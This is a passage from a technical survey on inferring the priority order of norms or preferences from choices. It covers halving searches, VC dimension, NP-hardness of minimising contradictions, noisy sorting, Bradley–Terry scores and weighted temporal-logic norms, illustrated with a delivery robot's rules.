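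When the preferred values are unknown, Booth and colleagues add one question at each stage, between two options that differ on every remaining attribute. The most important of these attributes decides the answer, so the winning option must have that attribute's preferred value. The learner doesn't yet know which attribute that is, but can treat all the winner's values as preferred and continue the halving search. Wrong guesses about the less important attributes don't affect the search, because those attributes don't decide the answers. The extra question per attribute raises the total for ten attributes from about 22 to about 32.

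Learning the preferred values as well as the order also takes few extra examples when the examples are random. Schmitt and Martignon prove that the VC dimension is exactly n when the learner has to find both. It is at least n because we can ask one question about each attribute on its own, and the answers can come in any combination. It is at most n because we can write any such ordering as n weights that are powers of two, with signs set by the preferred values, and n weights with a fixed threshold have a VC dimension of n.

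Riggle's figure for the VC dimension was n − 1 when the preferred values are known. With ten attributes, not knowing these values multiplies the number of possible models by 1,024 but raises the VC dimension by only one. By the counting argument used for linguistic constraints, the number of random comparisons sufficient for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence rises from about 180 to about 250.

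A learner might instead know the order of importance but be unsure how well each option does on each attribute. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026) compares how many noisy measurements are needed to find the best option under a lexicographic order and under a Pareto order, in which one option beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on some. Suppose one option is better on five of ten objectives and its rival is better on the other five, all by the same margin. The lexicographic learner needs five times as many measurements as the Pareto learner, because it can use only the top objective while the Pareto learner can pool evidence from several. But if one option is better on all ten, by 0.1 on the least important and by 1 on the rest, the lexicographic learner needs only a hundredth as many measurements as the Pareto learner.

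### Choosing among the orderings that fit

Often the learner can only use the choices already on record. Schmitt and Martignon's greedy method works like Recursive Constraint Demotion, and it also finds an ordering that fits all the data whenever one exists. Unlike Recursive Constraint Demotion, it can continue when every remaining attribute contradicts some choice. It then picks the attribute that contradicts the fewest choices and deletes every choice in which the two options differ on that attribute.

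Psychologists have proposed a simpler procedure, called take-the-best, as a model of how people decide quickly. It ranks attributes by their validity, which is the share of choices that an attribute predicts correctly, out of those in which the options differ on it. Schmitt and Martignon show that this can fail even when an ordering fits all the data. Their example has four choices, given here for the robot in the W, L and e notation of the ranking conditions:

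| Choice | Pavement | Punctuality | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | W | L |
| 2 | W | L | e |
| 3 | W | L | W |
| 4 | e | W | W |

The pavement rule correctly predicts the robot's choice both times it applies, quiet two times out of three, and punctuality two times out of four. Take-the-best therefore ranks quiet above punctuality and gets the first choice wrong. But both of punctuality's failures came in choices that the pavement rule decided, and the greedy method deletes those choices once it has placed the pavement rule. Punctuality then fits both remaining choices and goes second. An observer who ranked norms by how often the robot sacrifices them could make the same mistake as take-the-best.

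When several orderings fit the choices, the greedy method picks one arbitrarily. *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) instead takes a vote among them. It also allows for attributes that don't matter to the person, a case in which Dombi and colleagues' algorithm for recorded choices gives no answer.

One of their methods, model voting, approximates the halving algorithm by drawing a random sample of the orderings that fit the observed choices and going with the majority's prediction. The other, variable voting, starts with every attribute in first place. In each choice, the highest-placed attributes on which the options differ vote, and if the result is wrong or tied, those that voted for the rejected option drop one place. On Tuesday, the pavement and punctuality rules would tie, so punctuality would drop to second place. On Wednesday,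 pavement would tie with quiet, and quiet would drop too. The number of mistakes variable voting makes grows at most in proportion to n².

Yaman and colleagues tested the methods on simulated preferences with 15 attributes, using between 2 and 20 observed choices. On average, both voting methods predicted new choices significantly better than the greedy method at every sample size. The researchers ran the greedy method 200 times on each data set. After two observations, its worst run predicted only about 30 per cent of new choices correctly, which is worse than chance.

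Voting can't make up for missing evidence, and it would end in a tie for the robot at the suburban lawn. Variable voting also keeps untested attributes at the top of the ranking. After Wednesday it would correctly predict that land outranks quiet, but it would predict the same of a trivial rule that had never conflicted with anything.

Prior knowledge about which attributes matter most can rule out most orderings before the learner observes any choices. Nine attributes allow more than 900,000 orderings, counting those that ignore some attributes. If the learner knows which three attributes matter most and which three matter least, only 646 remain. In Yaman and colleagues' experiments, this kind of knowledge improved predictions most when there were few observations.

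### When no ordering fits

Choices sometimes contradict one another even when no one has made a mistake. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) generates some of its test data with a lexicographic semiorder, a rule under which an attribute decides the choice only if the options differ on it by more than a threshold.

Suppose the robot cares first about lateness and then about noise, but ignores differences in lateness of two minutes or less. Route A is on time and loud, route B is two minutes late and quieter, and route C is four minutes late and quieter still. The robot prefers B to A and C to B, because each is quieter and the difference in lateness is too small to count. But it prefers A to C, because a four-minute difference does count. An observer who didn't know about the threshold would find that neither ordering of the two rules fits all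 three choices.

If no ordering fits every choice, the natural fallback is to look for the one that contradicts the fewest. Schmitt and Martignon prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast method solves every case unless P = NP. Their proof has a simple version in terms of norms. Suppose that for each of many rules, one choice shows that punctuality outranks it, and that for certain pairs of these rules, another choice shows that at least one of the pair outranks punctuality. Putting a rule above punctuality contradicts one choice, and so does putting both rules of a listed pair below it. The best ordering therefore puts the smallest set of rules above punctuality that includes at least one from each pair. Finding such a set is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

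The problem is NP-complete even if every conflict involves only two rules. Contradictory choices then form cycles, and the learner must find the fewest choices to disregard so that no cycles remain.

Even a nearly optimal ordering is hard to find. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an ordering whose number of errors is within a fixed factor of the minimum, whether that factor is 2 or 1,000. The greedy method makes at most n times the minimum number of errors, and Schmitt and Martignon construct cases where it makes n/2 times the minimum. One of these cases has six attributes and six choices. One attribute explains four choices and contradicts two. Four others each contradict one choice and explain none, and the sixth never differs between the options. The greedy method puts the useful attribute last because it has the most errors, and so gets all six choices wrong. Putting that attribute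 first gives only two errors.

A guarantee about the number of correct predictions is easier to get. Schmitt and Martignon have a fast method that, when the preferred values are unknown, gets at least half as many choices right as the best model does. This guarantee is weak, since any set of preferred values, or else its exact opposite, would do as well. If the best ordering predicts 999 of 1,000 choices correctly, a method that predicts 500 correctly has about half as many successes but 500 times as many errors. *Randomized Algorithms*, in *Operations Research*, covers the kind of consumer data that Kohli and Jedidi used, in which every option has one level of each attribute. The problem is still NP-hard for such data, but there are fast approximations with useful guarantees.

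These results concern the difficulty of computing the best ordering for a set of recorded choices. Collecting more choices wouldn't make this easier. By a standard extension of the counting argument, about 3,800 random choices are enough, with 95 per cent confidence, to bring the error rate for ten rules within 10 percentage points of the best that any ordering can achieve. For 200 rules, about 173,000 are enough, which a fleet of robots might record in a few weeks.

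The computational difficulty hardly matters for short lists of norms. The number of choices that the next norm in the ordering mispredicts depends on which norms rank above it, but not on the order of those norms. A computer can therefore search through sets of norms instead of orderings. Ten norms form only 1,024 sets, and twenty form about a million.

### Conditional priorities

A fixed ordering also fails when the agent has variable priorities. Preference researchers study the kind in which the importance of one attribute depends on the value of another. For example, the robot might normally rank punctuality above quiet, but reverse that order when it can't avoid crossing private land.

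Booth and colleagues represent such preferences as a tree. In their example, a woman buying a computer cares most about getting a laptop. Among laptops, she cares next about colour and prefers yellow. Among desktops, she cares more about the DVD drive than the colour, and she prefers black. The type of computer therefore affects both how important colour is and which colour she prefers.

An attribute's preferred value and its place in the importance order can depend only on more important attributes. When the learner reaches an attribute, the two options agree on everything above it, so they follow the same branch of the tree. If the preferred colour depended on a less important attribute, such as the drive, two computers might differ in both colour and drive, and each computer's drive would call for a different colour preference.

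The halving method still works, but the learner has to repeat it for each branch. After finding that injury comes first, the learner looks for the second rule among options that all avoid injury, and again among options that all cause it. Each level down doubles the number of searches. With known preferred values, the total is

g(n) = log₂ n + 2 log₂(n − 1) + 4 log₂(n − 2) + … + 2^(n−2) log₂ 2.

Booth and colleagues give the number of questions for six kinds of preference, shown here with the figures for ten attributes:

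| Order of importance | Preferred values known | Unknown but fixed | Unknown and conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | log₂(n!), about 22 | n + log₂(n!), about 32 | 2ⁿ − 1 + log₂(n!), about 1,045 |
| Conditional | g(n), about 747 | n + g(n), about 757 | 2ⁿ − 1 + g(n), about 1,770 |

Conditional importance raises the number of questions needed from about 22 to about 750. (The formulas don't round up at each stage; with whole questions, the halving method needs up to 25 and 832.) About a third of the 750 concern the last two rules, because the learner has to ask which of them matters more for each of the 256 combinations of the other eight being kept or broken. Most of those combinations would be very rare on a real street.

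If the learner knows that the order can depend only on the top rule, about 40 questions are enough. Learning a few dependences that the learner already suspects takes far fewer questions than allowing for every possible one.

For learning from random examples, Booth and colleagues show that the VC dimension is 2ⁿ − 1 when the preferred values are conditional, whether or not the order of importance is conditional too. If an attribute's preferred value can differ in every branch, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2ⁿ − 1 places where a preferred value can be set. We can ask one question for each place, and the answers can come in any combination because each value can be set independently.

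The VC dimension can't be higher than 2ⁿ − 1 for any kind of consistent preference. With n two-valued attributes there are 2ⁿ possible options. If we draw a line between the two options in each of 2ⁿ questions, some of the lines must form a loop. In one combination of answers, the person prefers each option in the loop to the next, all the way round, which is inconsistent. For ten attributes the VC dimension is 1,023, the same as if the learner knew only that the person's preferences don't go in circles.

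Booth and colleagues give no VC dimension for the case where only importance is conditional, but it is at least 2^(n−2), or 256 for ten rules, because the last two rules can rank in either order for each combination of the others. By the counting argument, about 5,200 random comparisons are enough, compared with 180 for a fixed order. They point out that decision trees have a VC dimension of similar size and that researchers have learned them successfully in practice.

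Finding a tree that fits error-free data is usually easy. A version of the greedy method works for five of the six kinds of preference. The exception is when importance is conditional and the preferred values are unknown but fixed. Suppose a shopper makes four choices:

- a yellow laptop with a DVD writer over a black one with a reader
- a yellow laptop with a writer over a yellow one with a reader
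- a black desktop with a reader over a yellow one with a writer
- a black desktop with a writer over a yellow one with a reader

The greedy method might start with the laptops and conclude that colour comes next and that the shopper prefers yellow. Both desktop choices contradict this, and no single preference about the drive explains them both, so the method fails. In a tree that does fit, the shopper always prefers black and prefers a writer, but the drive matters more for laptops and colour matters more for desktops. The method failed because a decision about laptops also fixed the preferred colour for desktops. Booth and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is NP-complete. When the preferred colour can differ between laptops and desktops, the problem is easy again, although there are more trees to consider.

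If the data contain errors, minimising the number of contradictions is NP-complete for all six kinds. Conditional models can also fit a mistake as an exception, which fixed orderings can't. If the robot once chose punctuality over quiet on private land by accident, a learner using a conditional model might infer that the robot always ranks punctuality above quiet there.

*Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) extends the greedy method from comparisons between two options to more general preference statements. Its consistency check runs in polynomial time for fairly expressive languages and was fast in experiments.

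### Learning from chosen options alone

All these methods require a record of what the person rejected, but an online shop may know only what its customers bought. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) study this case in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*. They assume that the more a person prefers an option, the more often it appears in the record. Their study follows earlier work that included tests on data from the car manufacturer Renault.

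An ordering of the attributes gives every possible option a rank, starting with 1 for the best. The robot's five rules have 32 combinations of kept and broken. Keeping them all has rank 1, breaking only quiet has rank 2, breaking only punctuality has rank 3, and breaking only the injury rule has rank 17. The ranking loss of a learned ordering is

(average rank of chosen options under the learned ordering − their average rank under the true ordering) / number of possible options.

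Suppose the robot keeps every rule on 70 per cent of trips, breaks only the quiet rule on 20 per cent and breaks only the punctuality rule on 10 per cent. The average rank under the true ordering is 1.4. If the learner swaps punctuality and quiet, the average rank rises to 1.5 and the loss is 0.1/32, or about 0.003. If the learner instead moves quiet from the bottom to the top, the average rank is 4.3 and the loss is about 0.09. That ordering meets a target of 0.1 even though it puts avoiding noise above avoiding injury.

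Finding the ordering with the lowest average rank is easy. With two-valued attributes, the learner takes the more common value of each attribute as the preferred one, then sorts the attributes, starting with the one whose other value appears least often. For the robot, this means the rule it breaks least often ranks highest. Unlike minimising contradictions, this stays easy when the data are noisy, because the learner can score each attribute separately.

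Fargier and colleagues prove that the number of recorded choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. For n two-valued attributes with a fixed order, their bound is

m = (18/ε²) × (ln 2 + ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)),

where ε is the acceptable ranking loss and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 11,000 choices are enough for ten attributes, about 12,100 for twenty and about 16,200 for 200. For pairwise comparisons, the counting argument gave 180, 450 and 8,660, although with a different measure of error.

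Logarithmic growth is consistent with the earlier results, in which the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to n. Those results cover every distribution of comparisons, including one in which all the conflicts are among the lowest-ranked attributes. Ranking loss gives such conflicts little weight, because the top attribute can move an option by half the length of the list, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on.

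Each record can also carry more information than the yes-or-no answers assumed by the log₂(n!) minimum. A record of which of ten rules the robot kept has 1,024 possible values. For n rules, the same counting argument lowers the minimum to log₂(n!)/n records, which grows like log n.

Some models let several attributes share a level of importance, as with the merged rules in some rulebooks. Bräuning, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2017) learn such models from pairwise comparisons, and *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) treats the ordinary lexicographic order as the special case with one attribute per level. If two attributes can share a level, Fargier and colleagues' bound on the number of choices needed for ten attributes rises from about 11,000 to about 184,000.

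The assumption about frequency is weak for norms, because how often a robot breaks a rule depends on how often it faces a conflict over that rule, as well as on the rule's priority. Suppose the streets are wide and the robot rarely needs its buzzer, so it breaks the quiet rule on 5 per cent of trips and the punctuality rule on 20 per cent. The method would rank quiet above punctuality, even if the robot had sounded its buzzer whenever doing so would save time. A longer record of the same streets would increase the learner's confidence in the wrong order.

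## Conflicts that are not always resolved the same way

Looking for the ordering with the fewest contradictions treats every contradiction alike. An observer who knows how the robot goes wrong can work out how much evidence is enough, or that no amount is. Suppose the robot has a true ordering but sometimes acts against it. Its mistakes could follow one of three patterns:

- **Independent errors.** The camera sometimes misreads the scene, and each misreading has nothing to do with the last. Repeating the conflict averages the errors out.
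- **Recurring errors.** A programming slip makes the robot resolve one particular conflict wrongly every time. Repetition gives the same wrong answer.
- **Errors that depend on closeness.** The robot almost never sacrifices injury to quiet, but it often gets punctuality against quiet wrong, because those two rules matter about equally.

### Errors that repetition averages out

Suppose the robot goes against its ordering in 20 per cent of conflicts, whichever two rules are involved. An observer stages the same conflict k times and goes with the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most

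e^(−2k(1/2 − p)²),

where p is the error rate. For p = 0.2 this is e^(−0.18k).

Ten rules have nine adjacent pairs. Suppose the observer knows which pairs these are, perhaps because the manufacturer has supplied a list to check. The chance that at least one of the nine majorities is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). For 95 per cent confidence, we need 9e^(−0.18k) ≤ 0.05, so k must be at least ln(180)/0.18, or about 28.8. The observer therefore needs 29 answers per pair, or 261 in all, compared with nine from a reliable robot.

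Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound, and summing the binomial probabilities directly shows that 15 answers per pair are enough. The observer can need even fewer on average by not fixing the number in advance. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a procedure that updates the odds after every answer and stops once they are high enough. At a 20 per cent error rate, each answer multiplies the odds by four in favour of the rule it supports. The observer can therefore stop when one rule is four answers ahead, at odds of 256 to 1. This takes fewer than seven answers per pair on average, or about 60 for all nine pairs.

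The number of answers needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50 per cent. With a fixed number of answers per pair, Hoeffding's inequality gives 260 per pair at a 40 per cent error rate and 1,039 at 45 per cent. Halving the distance from 50 per cent quadruples the number.

If every pair of rules has the same error rate, an observer can order two rules that are next to each other in the ordering only by seeing them conflict with each other, as with reliable answers. This is slow if the observer does not choose which conflicts to see. Ten rules form 45 pairs, so seeing one particular adjacent pair 15 times takes 15 × 45 = 675 random conflicts on average.

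Such an observer can get an approximate ordering sooner. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives a method for ranking n rules from m random comparisons, which here are conflicts. With high probability, it puts every rule within (n²/m) × log n × log log n places of its true position, up to a constant factor. Observing ten times as many conflicts reduces this bound to a tenth of its size.

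### Sorting with noisy answers

A learner who doesn't know which pairs are adjacent can run merge insertion and repeat each conflict until one rule leads by a set number of answers. For ten rules, merge insertion needs at most 22 conflicts. A lead of five answers keeps the chance of any mistake to about 2 per cent and takes at most 183 answers on average.

For long lists, this approach wastes answers. Sorting takes about n log n comparisons, and the learner would have to repeat each one a number of times proportional to log n, because more comparisons mean more chances of a mistake. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) proves that this extra factor of log n is unnecessary. Sorting n items with a chance Q of any mistake in the final order takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log(n/Q), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant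 factor.

Their method inserts items one at a time, using a binary search that can backtrack. At each stage, the learner checks whether the new item belongs in the part of the list the search has reached, and goes back if the answers indicate that it doesn't. A wrong answer early on then adds a few steps instead of spoiling the result, so the learner can move on without being sure of each answer.

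Finding only the top rule takes fewer comparisons. For a fixed chance of error, Feige and colleagues need a number proportional to n, without the logarithm. They use a knockout tournament that compares each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. Mistakes in the early rounds matter less because the top rule is only one of many that could be knocked out, so the repeated comparisons can wait until few rules remain.

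Gu and Xu find the exact constant for sorting. For long lists and a vanishing chance of error, the number of comparisons needed is

(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))) × n log₂ n,

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one noisy answer, measured in bits. At a 10 per cent error rate, earlier results had left the constant somewhere between 1.88 and 6.21, and the formula gives 2.28. At 20 per cent it is 4.43, and at 40 per cent it is about 43.

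The first term covers finding the ordering. An ordering of n items contains about n log₂ n bits, so finding it takes at least that number divided by the bits per answer. The second term covers confirming every adjacent pair, which the learner would have to do even if it were given the correct ordering to check.

Gu and Xu prove that the same comparisons mostly can't both show roughly where an item belongs and settle the final order, so the numbers needed for the two tasks add up. Comparisons between distant items provide nearly all the information about rough position, while only comparisons between close neighbours can settle the final order. Their algorithm therefore separates the tasks by sorting a small sample of the items, using it to divide the rest into short sublists with only moderate confidence, and then sorting each sublist with high confidence. A method that relies entirely on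 binary insertion uses twice as many comparisons as necessary to settle the final order.

### Errors that recur

Now suppose each pair of rules has a 20 per cent chance of a programming slip that makes the robot resolve conflicts between them wrongly every time. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study this model and compare it to a football league in which each pair of teams plays only once. The observer gets one answer per pair, and some are wrong.

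If the answer for an adjacent pair is wrong, the ordering with those two rules swapped fits the answers better than the true ordering. The true ordering can therefore be the best fit only if the answer for every adjacent pair is correct. The chance of this is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, for five rules, 13 per cent for ten and 1.4 per cent for twenty. Averaged over all orderings, no method can find the true ordering more often than this, even with unlimited observation.

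An error between rules that are far apart does less harm. Suppose the delivery robot gets just one of its ten pairs wrong:

- If it wrongly puts quiet above punctuality, its neighbour, the answers fit the swapped ordering perfectly and the observer has no sign that anything is wrong.
- If it wrongly puts quiet above pavement, which is two places higher, the answers for pavement, punctuality and quiet form a circle. Three orderings each contradict one answer, and the observer can't choose between them.
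- If it wrongly puts quiet above injury, only the true ordering contradicts as few as one answer. The other rules all rank below injury and above quiet, so they outvote the mistake.

Braverman and Mossel prove a general version of this for long lists. They consider the ordering that contradicts the fewest answers, which is also the most likely one if all pairs have the same error rate. With high probability, the total displacement of its items is proportional to the list's length n, so the average displacement stays bounded as the list grows. The largest displacement grows only like log n. Gu and Xu add that later researchers achieved the same displacements with a fast algorithm for error rates below one in 16, and that no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor.

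These guarantees don't help with ten or twenty norms. At a 20 per cent error rate, the constant in Braverman and Mossel's proof allows norms to be about 100 places out of position on average. They also show that the best-fitting ordering can be found in polynomial time, although the general problem is NP-hard, because random errors leave the best-fitting ordering close to the true one. But the exponent grows like 1/γ⁴, where γ is the distance of the error rate from a half. At a 20 per cent error rate, 1/γ⁴ is about 123. For a short list, it is more practical to search through sets of rules, as for any contradictory record.

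An observer can easily mistake a recurring error for a firm priority. If the robot favours punctuality over quiet in 40 of 50 repetitions, the observer can see that it makes mistakes. If it favours quiet in all 50, either quiet ranks higher or the robot makes the same error every time. More repetitions can't distinguish these explanations, but staging the same conflict on a different street or in different weather might, if the error occurs only in some situations.

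### Errors between rules of similar importance

The usual model of errors that depend on closeness gives each rule a positive score. If rule i has score sᵢ and rule j has score sⱼ, the robot favours i in a conflict between them with probability

sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. It is common in sport and taste-testing, and researchers have used it to rank the values of language models. Only the ratios of the scores matter, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the model's probabilities.

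Suppose the robot's scores are 1,000 for the injury norm, 100 for land, 50 for pavement, 10 for punctuality and 9 for quiet. It then favours the injury norm over the land norm in 91 per cent of conflicts, land over pavement in 67 per cent, pavement over punctuality in 83 per cent and punctuality over quiet in 53 per cent. It therefore injures someone in one of every 11 conflicts between injury and private land, even though the injury norm has ten times the score. The ratio must be far larger to represent a robot that almost never does this.

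Ren, Liu and Shroff's work on exact ranking shows how such unequal error rates affect the number of comparisons. For each item, take the gap between 50 per cent and the probability that the higher-ranked item wins, using the neighbour for which this gap is smallest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/gap² over the items, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For the robot:

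| Rule | Closest neighbour | Gap | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Land | 0.409 | 6 |
| Land | Pavement | 0.167 | 36 |
| Pavement | Land | 0.167 | 36 |
| Punctuality | Quiet | 0.026 | 1,444 |
| Quiet | Punctuality | 0.026 | 1,444 |

Punctuality and quiet account for 97 per cent of the total of 2,966. If quiet had a score of 5 instead of 9, the total would fall to about 150. Almost all the effort of learning the exact ordering therefore goes into ranking two rules to which the robot gives nearly equal priority.

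Ren and Liu's algorithm comes within a constant factor of this minimum, under mild conditions, and does not need the gaps as input. For each new item, it assumes a gap and tries to insert the item into the list. If the assumed gap is too large, the algorithm usually returns "unsure" instead of inserting the item in the wrong place, and it tries again with a smaller gap. As a result, only items with small gaps need many comparisons.

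If answers are almost always right, asking for the best of m items instead of comparing pairs divides the number of questions needed by about log m. But Ren and Liu prove that when the chance of choosing an item is proportional to its score, asking about more than two items at a time reduces the number of questions by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

The learner can also stop early and accept an approximate ranking. Suppose the robot favours punctuality over quiet in 53 per cent of conflicts. An observer who ranks the two rules the wrong way round, and always predicts that the robot will follow the higher-ranked one, will be right 47 per cent of the time instead of 53, which is a small loss if the aim is to predict behaviour. Insisting on an order may also be a mistake here, since a robot with no priority between the two rules would behave almost identically.

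### When the scores exist

The usual estimate is the set of scores that makes the observed choices most likely. Zermelo's method starts with any positive scores. It then replaces each rule's score with the number of conflicts the rule has won, divided by the sum of 1/(its score + its opponent's score) over all its conflicts. It repeats this step with the new scores. When the scores settle, each rule's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

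But best-fitting scores don't always exist. Lester Ford gave the condition in *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (1957). However we divide the rules into two groups, some rule in each group must have beaten some rule in the other. Hunter restates this using a graph. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each conflict, there must be a route along the arrows from every rule to every other. When this condition holds, the best-fitting scores exist and are unique, except that they can all be multiplied by the same number.

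The condition can fail in two ways. First, the courier's street and warehouse rules never conflict with each other, so the data can't determine the scores of one list relative to the other. Second, if the robot never sacrifices the injury rule, raising the injury score always makes the data more likely, so there is no best value.

Strict priority produces this second failure. A robot that follows its ordering without error has no finite Bradley–Terry scores, even if an observer has seen every pair and knows the ordering exactly. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows how to interpret such data. If the arrows lead from one rule to another but not back, the estimated probability that the first wins is 1. If they lead both ways, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and if they lead neither way, the data do not constrain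 it. For an error-free robot, this gives the same partial ordering as the earlier methods.

Checking the arrows before estimating the scores also avoids a practical problem. Butler and Whelan note that when an estimate is infinite or zero, the usual procedures converge slowly or not at all, and a program that stops after a fixed number of steps will still print a finite score. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) examines when estimates exist for a wider family of models.

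### How the pattern of conflicts affects the error

Even when the scores exist, the accuracy of the observer's estimates depends on which pairs it has seen. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) study this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. They measure the total squared error in the estimated logarithms of the scores when the observer divides m comparisons equally among the available pairs.

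With n rules, the error is proportional to n²/m if every pair can conflict, and no other pattern of conflicts improves on this by more than a constant factor. A hub, in which one rule conflicts with each of the others and these don't conflict with each other, has the same error to within a constant factor. A chain, a ring, and two clusters joined by a single pair all have errors of at least n³/m in the worst case.

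For a simpler setting, in which each comparison gives a noisy measurement of the difference between two log scores, Shah and colleagues have a formula that covers all these patterns. The table applies it to the same number of comparisons in each case, with the error for comparing every pair set to 1:

| Pairs that conflict | 10 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1 | 1 |
| Hub | 1.8 | 2.0 |
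| Ring | 2.0 | 17 |
| Two equal clusters joined by one pair | 2.5 | 14 |
| Chain | 3.7 | 34 |

The chain does badly because errors accumulate along it. To compare the top rule with the bottom one, the observer has to add up the estimated differences between each pair of neighbouring rules. In the two clusters, every comparison between a rule in one cluster and a rule in the other depends on a single pair. The same would be true of the courier's robot if the only conflict between its lists were between the pavement rule and the fire-exit rule.

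With reliable answers, a chain of adjacent pairs was the best set of conflicts a teacher could choose. It still works well for finding the order when answers vary. In the simpler setting, with the same total number of comparisons, it measures the difference between two neighbours exactly as accurately as comparing every pair. Its large errors are in the differences between distant rules, which matter for predicting how often the robot will break an important rule to follow a minor one.

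An observer who can choose which pairs of rules to test doesn't need to test them all. Shah and colleagues show that testing each rule against only a few others also gives an error proportional to n²/m, if the pairs form a well-connected pattern called an expander. With 200 rules, each tested against six others, the observer would stage 600 kinds of conflict instead of 19,900.

### Ranking rules that never conflict

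The hub did well even though, with reliable answers, a hub of ten rules around punctuality left 2,880 orderings possible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same conflicts eventually reveal the whole ordering.

The extra information comes from the robot's mistakes. Suppose it favours land over punctuality 90 per cent of the time and pavement over punctuality 80 per cent of the time. The model then gives land nine times punctuality's score and pavement four times. It therefore ranks land above pavement and predicts that the robot would favour land in 9/13, or 69 per cent, of conflicts between the two, although nobody has observed one. If the robot made no mistakes, land and pavement would both beat punctuality every time, and the observer couldn't tell which of them ranked higher.

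This inference assumes that all the rules lie on a common scale, so that how often a rule beats punctuality measures its importance. Suppose the robot ranks pavement above land, but its camera sees garden fences clearly and often misses the edge of the pavement. Land could then beat punctuality in 90 per cent of their conflicts, and pavement in only 80 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model would wrongly rank land above pavement, and watching more conflicts with punctuality would make the observer more confident in that ranking.

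Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) examine weaker assumptions in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*. One is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a higher-ranked item to beat any third item at least as often as a lower-ranked one does. Land would still rank above pavement under this assumption, but the robot could favour land in anything from 50 to 90 per cent of their conflicts. If every pair has the same error rate, the observer learns nothing from conflicts with punctuality about the order of two rules that both outrank it.

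For models with a common scale, earlier results, including those of Shah and colleagues, imply that unlimited data on any connected set of pairs determine every probability, even for pairs that were never compared. Pananjady and colleagues prove that without the scale, many connected patterns of comparisons leave large errors no matter how much data there is. They also show that estimation becomes possible again for many common patterns if items are assigned to positions in the pattern at random. Random assignment is hard to rely on for norms, because conflicting rules are often written for the same place or purpose, and their authors may have given them similar priorities.

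The observer can test whether the rules share a common scale if the conflicts form loops. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of land against pavement, multiplied by the odds of pavement against punctuality, must equal the odds of land against punctuality. Ten rules have nine independent score ratios, so observing all 45 pairs leaves 36 independent checks of this kind. A hub has only nine pairs and no loops, so the model will fit any set of win rates perfectly, whether or not the rules share a scale.

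## Behaviour of a robot whose rules have weights

So far, the observer has treated each conflict as a single, self-contained choice. But on a real delivery, the robot makes a long series of small moves, and a move that breaks no rule can still matter because of where it leads. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives an early method for inferring the importance of norms from this kind of behaviour. The method assumes that the agent, like the paper's simulated cleaning robot, has weighted rules, and that the observer knows the rules but not the weights.

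### Fitting weights to demonstrations

The method expresses each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "at some point" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two examples are "always stay on the pavement" and "don't enter until someone invites you". A reward that depends only on where the robot is now can't capture the second norm, because whether the robot may enter depends on what happened earlier.

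A logical formula is simply true or false of a whole journey. A robot that leaves the pavement for one second breaks "always stay on the pavement" just as much as one that never uses it. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore measure violations by their duration. The violation cost of a journey is the smallest number of time steps we would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the norm, with later steps counting for less:

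violation cost = the minimum, over sets J of deleted steps, of the sum of γᵗ for each step t in J.

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is off the pavement at steps 0, 1 and 2, the cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Discounting keeps the cost finite even if the violation never ends.

The total cost of a journey is the weighted sum of its violation costs, and the robot acts to minimise the expected total. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the robot's behaviour, so the method scales them to add up to one.

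Kasenberg and Scheutz call the reliance on duration a critical assumption and say it is probably false of real moral norms. Running someone over, for example, may take a single time step.

To find the weights, the learner does the following:

1. For each situation the demonstrator met, it lists every move the demonstrator made there at least once, and treats these moves as equally acceptable.
2. It picks some weights and works out the expected violation cost of each move. It then gives each move a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a larger β makes the cheapest move more likely.
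3. It measures how far these probabilities are from the demonstrator's behaviour.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats.

The measure in step 3 is relative entropy, the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over the moves, where P is the observed probability and Q is the model's. Suppose the demonstrator always went straight on at one corner. If the weights give that move a probability of 90 per cent, the relative entropy is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. At 25 per cent, it is about 1.39.

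Step 1 discards a lot of information. A demonstrator that turned left 99 times and right once counts as having no preference between the two. In the Bradley–Terry model, such frequencies were the main evidence of how far apart two rules are. Kasenberg and Scheutz can ignore the frequencies because they assume the demonstrator acts optimally, so anything it does must be acceptable.

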